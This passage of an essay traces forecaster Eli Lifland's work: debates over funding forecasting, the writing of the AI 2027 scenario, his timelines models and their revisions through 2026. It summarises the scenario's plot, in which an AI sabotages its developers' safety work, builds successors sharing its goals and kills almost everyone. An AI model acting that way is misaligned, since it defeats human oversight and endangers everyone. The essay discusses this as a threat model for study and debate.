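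Even so, he did not think superintelligence was likely within a few years. Suppose a grant in 2024 would build a public health forecasting platform whose benefits would come ten years later. A straight line between Lifland's two figures gives a little over a one in three chance that superintelligence arrives before 2034. If its arrival made the platform worthless, the grant would lose about a third of its expected value. A grant that was otherwise 50% more valuable would make up for most of that loss, so timelines alone can't explain why he rated most forecasting grants *much* lower than AI safety grants. His rating also depended on his high estimate of the danger from AI and his low opinion of what the platforms had achieved.

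He soon conceded that the timelines argument was weaker than he had suggested. He and Gooen continued their debate in a podcast, and beneath Gooen and Lifland (2024), *Is Forecasting a Promising EA Cause Area?*, he listed the points he thought he had argued badly. He wrote that short timelines count heavily against forecasting things other than AI, but that their implications for forecasting AI itself are unclear. The benefits have less time to build up, but forecasters are closer to the most important decisions and know more about them. He also regretted comparing forecasting with waiting to see what happens, because trying to predict events forces people to build better models of the world, which help them interpret the events when they come.

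### Gooen's defence

Gooen agreed with much of the 2024 comment and thought that over 95% of Manifold and a lot of Metaculus was not useful at all. He disagreed mainly about what counts as useful, comparing forecasting to accounting, which rarely produces one large, visible decision but improves an organisation's direction. He relied on prediction markets himself and believed they had helped effective altruists make decisions. Lifland replied that he would love this to be true and that a convincing analysis would change his mind.

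The accounting comparison explains why benefits might be hard to see. But an organisation that stops keeping accounts soon gets into trouble, and neither man named an organisation that had suffered for lack of a crowd forecast.

Gooen also thought it unfair to compare forecasting with AI safety, which he believed had had more time to mature. He estimated that forecasting had only about thirty full-time researchers whom effective altruists might fund, so money spent on the best ideas could still change the field. Lifland doubted that AI safety had had more time, because Tetlock had studied forecasting for a long time and hardly anyone had worked on AI safety until the mid to late 2010s.

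Lifland and Gooen disagreed more deeply over how far to trust effective altruists' existing priorities. Gooen was nervous about a movement that put everything into its current best guess. He preferred to fund what he called epistemic infrastructure, the tools and institutions that help people reason well, and thought that 5 to 30% of the movement's resources might reasonably go to such internal research. Lifland asked whether that included Open Philanthropy's long reports on AI, and Gooen said it did. Their views were therefore closer than they had first seemed, since part of Gooen's budget would fund the work Lifland preferred. Lifland later said that he had probably sounded too harsh about projects unrelated to AI and too confident overall.

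### The dispute in 2026

*Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (Abramovitch, 2026) made the argument again two years later. Marcus Abramovitch had been the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold for about a year. He estimated that effective altruists had spent close to $100 million on forecasting but could show no clear improvement in decisions, whereas charities could point to cage-free hens and lives saved from malaria. He thought forecasting survived partly because it was fun and felt productive.

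Josh Rosenberg, who founded the Forecasting Research Institute with Tetlock and others and now runs it, replied that the institute had informed AI companies' safety policies and advised senior US national security officials. He said he could not publish most of the details. One public example was a tournament on existential risk, whose forecasters expected AI to master most existing benchmarks within a few years. That forecast helped prompt Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) to fund better benchmarks. This is some evidence of the influence that Lifland had failed to find in 2024, although outsiders cannot judge the confidential cases.

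Rosenberg's criticisms of his own field were similar to Lifland's. He wrote that typical experts and superforecasters had often underestimated AI progress, and that forecasts worked best alongside detailed research reports, which often did not exist. When a critic said that little remained of his defence without the AI examples, Rosenberg accepted that funders should compare the institute with other AI projects, a standard Lifland had applied in 2024. Coefficient Giving had meanwhile closed its separate forecasting fund, which gave out $15.9 million in 2025, and one commenter expected future forecasting grants to compete directly with other kinds of grants.

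The best argument for crowd forecasts in the discussion came from outside AI. Eva Vivalt, an economist who studies predictions of research results, reported that averaging several people's forecasts cut the squared error by about 60%, and that further adjustments removed about 60% of the rest, leaving about 16% of the original error. Researchers can use such forecasts to decide how large an experiment needs to be. Forecasters' biases can be measured and corrected in this field because the questions are narrow, similar to each other and soon answered, none of which is true of questions about an AI takeover.

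In a comment on the LessWrong copy of the post, Lifland asked whether Abramovitch meant only Tetlock's style of forecasting, and agreed that its record so far was not great. He said he was more excited about work like *AI 2027* and Open Philanthropy's reports, which involve deep thinking and are valuable mainly for things like new frameworks, and that this "is why I switched what I was working on". This is his plainest public statement that he changed his work because he preferred a different method, although he made it several years after the change.

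Abramovitch answered that his criticism also applied to *AI 2027*. He expected its predictions to fail even if they had twice as long to come true, and feared that AI safety researchers would look like the boy who cried wolf. Lifland said he was also quite worried about this but unsure how much harm it would do. One weakness of long research is that it is harder to score than a crowd forecast. A crowd forecaster who is wrong gets a bad Brier score, but readers may never agree on how well a report or scenario did, because it can be right in some places and wrong in others.

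However, accuracy on short-term forecasts does not necessarily show whose broader view of AI is right. In the same discussion, a commenter who ran surveys of year-ahead AI predictions reported that people who expected AGI before 2030 had been about as accurate as those who expected it later.

Lifland did expect crowd-style forecasting to become more useful as AGI approached, because the important questions would be easier to define, forecasters would have better trends to extend and AI could do much of the work. In 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* announced that AI forecasters had overtaken the best humans, and described users who were beating prediction markets and the stock market by wide margins. Rosenberg expected AI to make good forecasts over a hundred times cheaper, and to help find the questions that people's disagreements depend on by testing huge numbers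 of candidates. That would ease the shortage of good questions that had held Sage back in 2022.

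## Writing AI 2027 and revising its forecasts, 2024 to 2026

In January 2024, shortly before he argued for long research, Lifland began a large project of that kind, the first draft of what became *AI 2027*. He had some help from Kokotajlo, who was then working at OpenAI. The same month, Lifland answered a survey for a workshop on writing AI scenarios, and in March he published the workshop's materials on LessWrong under the username elifland.

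In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario covering 2022 to 2026. He left OpenAI in 2024 and called for more transparency from AI companies. He now directs the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that produced *AI 2027*, and Lifland is a researcher there. Thomas Larsen joined them around mid-2024, and the three became the scenario's full-time authors. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* dates the start of the project to that summer, probably because the full team formed then.

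Lifland told AXRP that Kokotajlo supplied the overall vision and much of the high-level story, though all three worked on every part. Romeo Dean worked part-time and forecast computing power and security. Towards the end, Lifland focused on forecasting timelines and takeoff. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, spent far less time on the project but rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. Lifland thought this probably contributed a great deal to the project's success.

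The scenario was the kind of concrete takeover story Lifland had told Gooen the field needed. Readers can point to the step that seems wrong or, if they agree, use the scenario to help decide what to work on. Lifland also expected more people to finish a story than an abstract argument.

The detail in AI 2027 makes the story as a whole very unlikely. The scenario had to give its AI particular goals, for example, and Lifland recalled thinking the chosen ones had perhaps a 10 or 20% chance of being right. Choosing the most likely event at every step also leaves out extraordinary events, even when at least one is likely to happen eventually. If the chance of such an event is 3% each month, the chance of at least one over the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 is about 63%. Lifland thought AI 2027 probably included too few of them.

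Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say they wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped that draft and started again. The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose AI gets steadily better at coding. In early 2027 the AI comes close to automating coding entirely, and China steals it. The AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, and this loop leads to superintelligence within about a year. Staff find signs that the AI is sabotaging their safety work, somebody leaks a memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of government and company officials votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, they decide not to. The AI builds successors that share its goals, robots build factories that make more robots, the American and Chinese AIs make a sham peace deal, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological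 weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company takes a few months to switch to a safer design, which works, and the peace deal is between an aligned American AI and a misaligned Chinese one.

The authors wrote the race ending first. They added the slowdown ending to show what success might look like, and because a single ending could have made them seem too confident. They also tried to write a hopeful ending in which making AI safe took much longer than a few months, but could not come up with believable politics for it. Lifland said that even in the slowdown ending, the company cannot be very confident that its AI is safe. He put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone below 50%, lower than the race ending suggests, because keeping humans alive would require very little from it.

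### Why 2027

The 2027 date came from Kokotajlo, whose median forecast for AGI was 2027 when the writing began and 2028 when the scenario appeared. Lifland's median was 2031. The authors kept 2027 partly because moving the story by a year or two would have meant a lot of rewriting, and partly because it was still about the most likely single year.

The most likely year can come well before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI an 8% chance of arriving before 2027, then 14% for 2027, 12% for 2028, 9% for 2029, 6% for 2030 and 5% for 2031. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2031, when the running total first passes 50%. Alexander, whose own median was also later, suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th percentile fast scenario, meaning he thought events would probably move more slowly but could not rule out this pace.

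### The time-horizon method

Lifland's timelines forecast, published with the scenario, began with coding because other capabilities could follow quickly once AI automates AI research. His main evidence came from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, then calculates an AI's "time horizon", the task length at which it succeeds half the time. By early 2026 the longest time horizon was about 14 hours, up from perhaps two hours a year earlier.

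The forecast needed estimates of how fast the horizon would grow and how long it would have to be before AI could replace a company's programmers. The milestone used in 2025 was a "superhuman coder", an AI worth as much to a company as thirty copies of each of its programmers, all working thirty times as fast.

The first estimate depends heavily on the shape of the curve. If the horizon doubles every six months, a one-hour horizon doubles ten times in 60 months and grows about a thousandfold, to roughly half a year of full-time work. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before, the first takes 6 months, the next 5.4, the next 4.86, and infinitely many take a total of 6/(1 − 0.9) = 60 months. The horizon then becomes infinite at 60 months, regardless of its starting length.

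The date depends heavily on the 10% figure. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after ten years, and if each takes 1% less, after fifty. Early data barely help to distinguish the curves, because after a year the steady one has completed 2 doublings and the one with the 10% reduction about 2.1.

Lifland gave 45% weight to steady doubling of the length of tasks AI can complete, 45% to shrinking doubling times and 10% to growth that slows down. In the shrinking case, he made each doubling take 10% less time than the last because that seemed roughly reasonable, but he had stronger reasons for expecting some reduction. An AI that beats the best humans at every task should succeed at tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite, and steady doubling would never reach infinity. He also thought that long tasks depend on general skills such as planning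 and noticing mistakes, and that an AI would need many more new skills to go from one-minute to five-minute tasks than from hundred-year to five-hundred-year projects.

These arguments suggest that the curve will eventually bend upwards, but they don't establish when. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked whether someone with different intuitions could fit the same data and put the infinite horizon in 2045. Lifland agreed that this was a real problem and that it was unavoidable until forecasters found a trend that more of them would extend the same way.

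For the milestones after automated coding, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated how long human researchers would need to reach each one without AI, then divided that time by how much AI would speed up the research. If humans alone would need three years and AI makes research five times as fast, the step takes about seven months. The human-only estimates were rough, and Lifland considered them the method's biggest weakness.

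### Reception and corrections

*AI 2027* received much more attention than Lifland had expected, at about the 90th percentile of his forecast. He was pleased that many readers now took the possibility of fast progress seriously, but the title led some to fixate on that year. He was disappointed that few people wrote good alternative scenarios, even though he and his co-authors had planned prizes for them.

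The timelines model drew sharper criticism, most prominently from titotal, a pseudonymous blogger. In a long reply published in December 2025, Lifland conceded that a graph the team had shared on Twitter did not represent a typical run of the model, and he dropped one of his arguments for shrinking doubling times. He also liked titotal's demonstration that the forecast's growth in time horizons fitted badly with its date for AI reaching the top score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. But he defended estimating that top score, which titotal had called a guess, because the alternative was to fit no curve.

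Lifland rejected nearly everything titotal said against the value of such forecasts. But his own answer to Filan supports titotal on one point, because the date did depend largely on intuition about the curve. The value of publishing such a forecast depends on readers understanding how much of it is judgement, and many newspaper readers did not understand this.

Another critic, Peter Johnson, had found problems before titotal did. The model's most important error concerned how AI speeds up AI research. In the model, if AI doubled researchers' speed, software improved twice as fast. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so if AI doubles their speed while the next improvement is twice as hard to find, progress continues at its old pace. The error made the forecast dates earlier.

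The team replaced the model at the end of the year. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had, largely because it assumed less help from AI before then. It used a weaker milestone, the automated coder, which a company would keep over its human programmers if it had to choose. Lifland now gave 90% weight to shrinking doubling times, with a wide range for how fast they would shrink.

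The new model also measures progress in effective compute instead of calendar time. Effective compute is the computing power used to train an AI, multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms and data. With ten times the computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, a company has thirty times the effective compute. Lifland preferred this measure because AI companies cannot keep increasing their spending and staff at the current rate into the 2030s. If AGI has not arrived by then, progress per year should slow, which gives his forecasts a long tail of late dates.

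The model also gives a condition for runaway progress from software alone. AI's skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, which the team calls research taste, must grow by a larger factor with each gain in software efficiency than the amount of research needed for the next gain. Suppose a tenfold gain in efficiency makes AI's research taste four times as good. If the next tenfold gain needs three times as much accumulated research, it takes three quarters as long as the last, and progress keeps accelerating. If it needs five times as much, it takes 25% longer. The team estimated the improvement in taste partly from surveys about how much researchers differ in taste, and the increase in required research from the history of AI progress since the 2010s.

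### How his median moved

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the median dates Lifland gave for AGI's arrival in forecasts up to January 2026. AGI here means an AI better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | AGI median | His main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2038 | Probably faster progress than he had expected, such as GPT-4 |
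| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Partly the time he spent around people with shorter timelines |
| December 2024 | 2032 | Early results from the timelines model, and high AI scores on RE-Bench |
| April 2025 | 2031 | Two versions of the finished model, with superhuman coder medians of 2027 and 2028 |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from the new model |
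| January 2026 | 2035 | The new model, with adjustments of his own |

Lifland's mid-2024 change to his forecast has the weakest support. In 2021 he had discounted short timelines because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to go into AI safety. Spending time with such people then helped shorten his own timelines. They may have given him good arguments, but he no longer remembered exactly why he had changed his mind.

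Lifland always adjusted the model's dates in his own forecasts. In April 2025 his median for a superhuman coder was 2030, later than in either version of the model, because he thought the model might be wrong or missing something. He added a year to get his median for AGI. In January 2026 his forecast for the automated coder was about a year and a half later than the new model's, but his forecast for AGI was a year and a half earlier, because the model left out AI's effect on chip development and the wider economy.

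Newspapers reported the new model in January 2026 as a retreat from a prediction of AGI in 2027. Several compared the most likely year in the old forecast with a median from the new one, which exaggerated the change. Some also attributed dates to Kokotajlo that came from Lifland's settings, then the default on the project's website. Kokotajlo's actual median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

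### Checking the scenario against events

AI 2027 was detailed enough to check against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared its numbers with what had happened and found progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. In the scenario, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, this would happen about 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected it to take longer still, because growth in computing power and staff would slow.

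The team got 65% by averaging categories, but averaging individual predictions gave 75%. The blog Second Thoughts raised a more serious objection, that the figure came mostly from measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. The team estimated that AI's boost to AI research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. A member of the team replied that AI companies' revenue, which had been at 80% of the prediction, had since overtaken it. Revenue shows that customers find AI useful, but the scenario's fast takeoff depends on faster research, so the 17% matters more in judging the forecast.

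By August 2026 the team had raised its estimate of the overall pace to between 70 and 90%. The AI Futures Project also listed some errors. In the scenario, China merges its AI companies into a national project by mid-2026, but this had not happened. The largest error was in predicting how prominent AI would be to the public. The one survey the team used to measure this showed no rise, though the team thought AI had become much more prominent over the past year. The scenario was about right in placing Chinese AI six months behind, since one analysis put the gap at seven months.

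### Shorter timelines again in 2026

Lifland's forecasts began to shorten again in the spring. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for an automated coder from early 2032 to mid-2030, and his median for AGI by about a year and a half, to around mid-2033. Newer models had continued METR's trend at its recent fast rate, and he cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.5. Sales of AI coding tools were also growing very quickly.

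METR's measure was becoming less useful, however, because the best models could do most of its tasks. In August the team added two other methods. One extrapolated the growth of AI companies' revenue, and the other extrapolated the growth in how much AI speeds up programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred the second in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo estimated that AI already made programmers twice as fast, that the gain over working without it doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. On these estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

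All three methods gave similar dates for an automated coder, which the authors found encouraging. This agreement is weaker evidence in Lifland's case, because he had looked at results from a simplified version of the speed-up method before choosing his own inputs. His median was January 2030, with a 10% chance of an automated coder by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070. He had pushed the date back in case the model had unknown flaws or AI ran short of useful data. He had made a similar adjustment in 2025 and thought events had vindicated it.

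That judgement changed within three months. METR had reported that Anthropic, a leading AI company, was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI itself caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which put this part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher, one that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers, to arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance of AGI before 2028.

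Lifland's median for a superhuman researcher must have moved at least two years earlier since August, because that milestone is harder to reach than an automated coder. If the new forecast is right, the early dates from the 2025 model were closer to the truth than his more cautious ones.

Some of the evidence for such a large revision was weak. METR's figure covered one company, and METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The team's own model had not predicted the change, and even with Kokotajlo's settings gave it less than a 4% chance. The team made a new forecast by keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. Those futures were unlikely outcomes of a model that had just failed, and the team could not settle why it had failed. The team also used simpler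 extrapolations, which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected that METR's report concerns only the automation of AI research, and that an AI could be superb at that and still need data from other fields, which may be slow to collect, before it outperformed experts in them. This objection applies to the forecast of AGI but not to the forecast of a superhuman researcher. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman researcher arriving in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and complained that forecasters should have made much of this revision months earlier, based on what AI companies were already saying.

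Lifland and his co-authors called for an immediate pause or substantial slowdown in frontier AI development, ideally followed by an international agreement. They had already described such an agreement in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario they published in the summer of 2026. While they were still writing it, Lifland said it would show the US government acting as the team hoped, in a world where AGI would otherwise arrive around 2030. To write it as a story, they had to decide what rules a treaty would need and how each country might respond. They wanted a plan with a very high chance of success, unlike the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, which had relied on luck. Their November forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so a pause like the one they recommend would also leave it untested.
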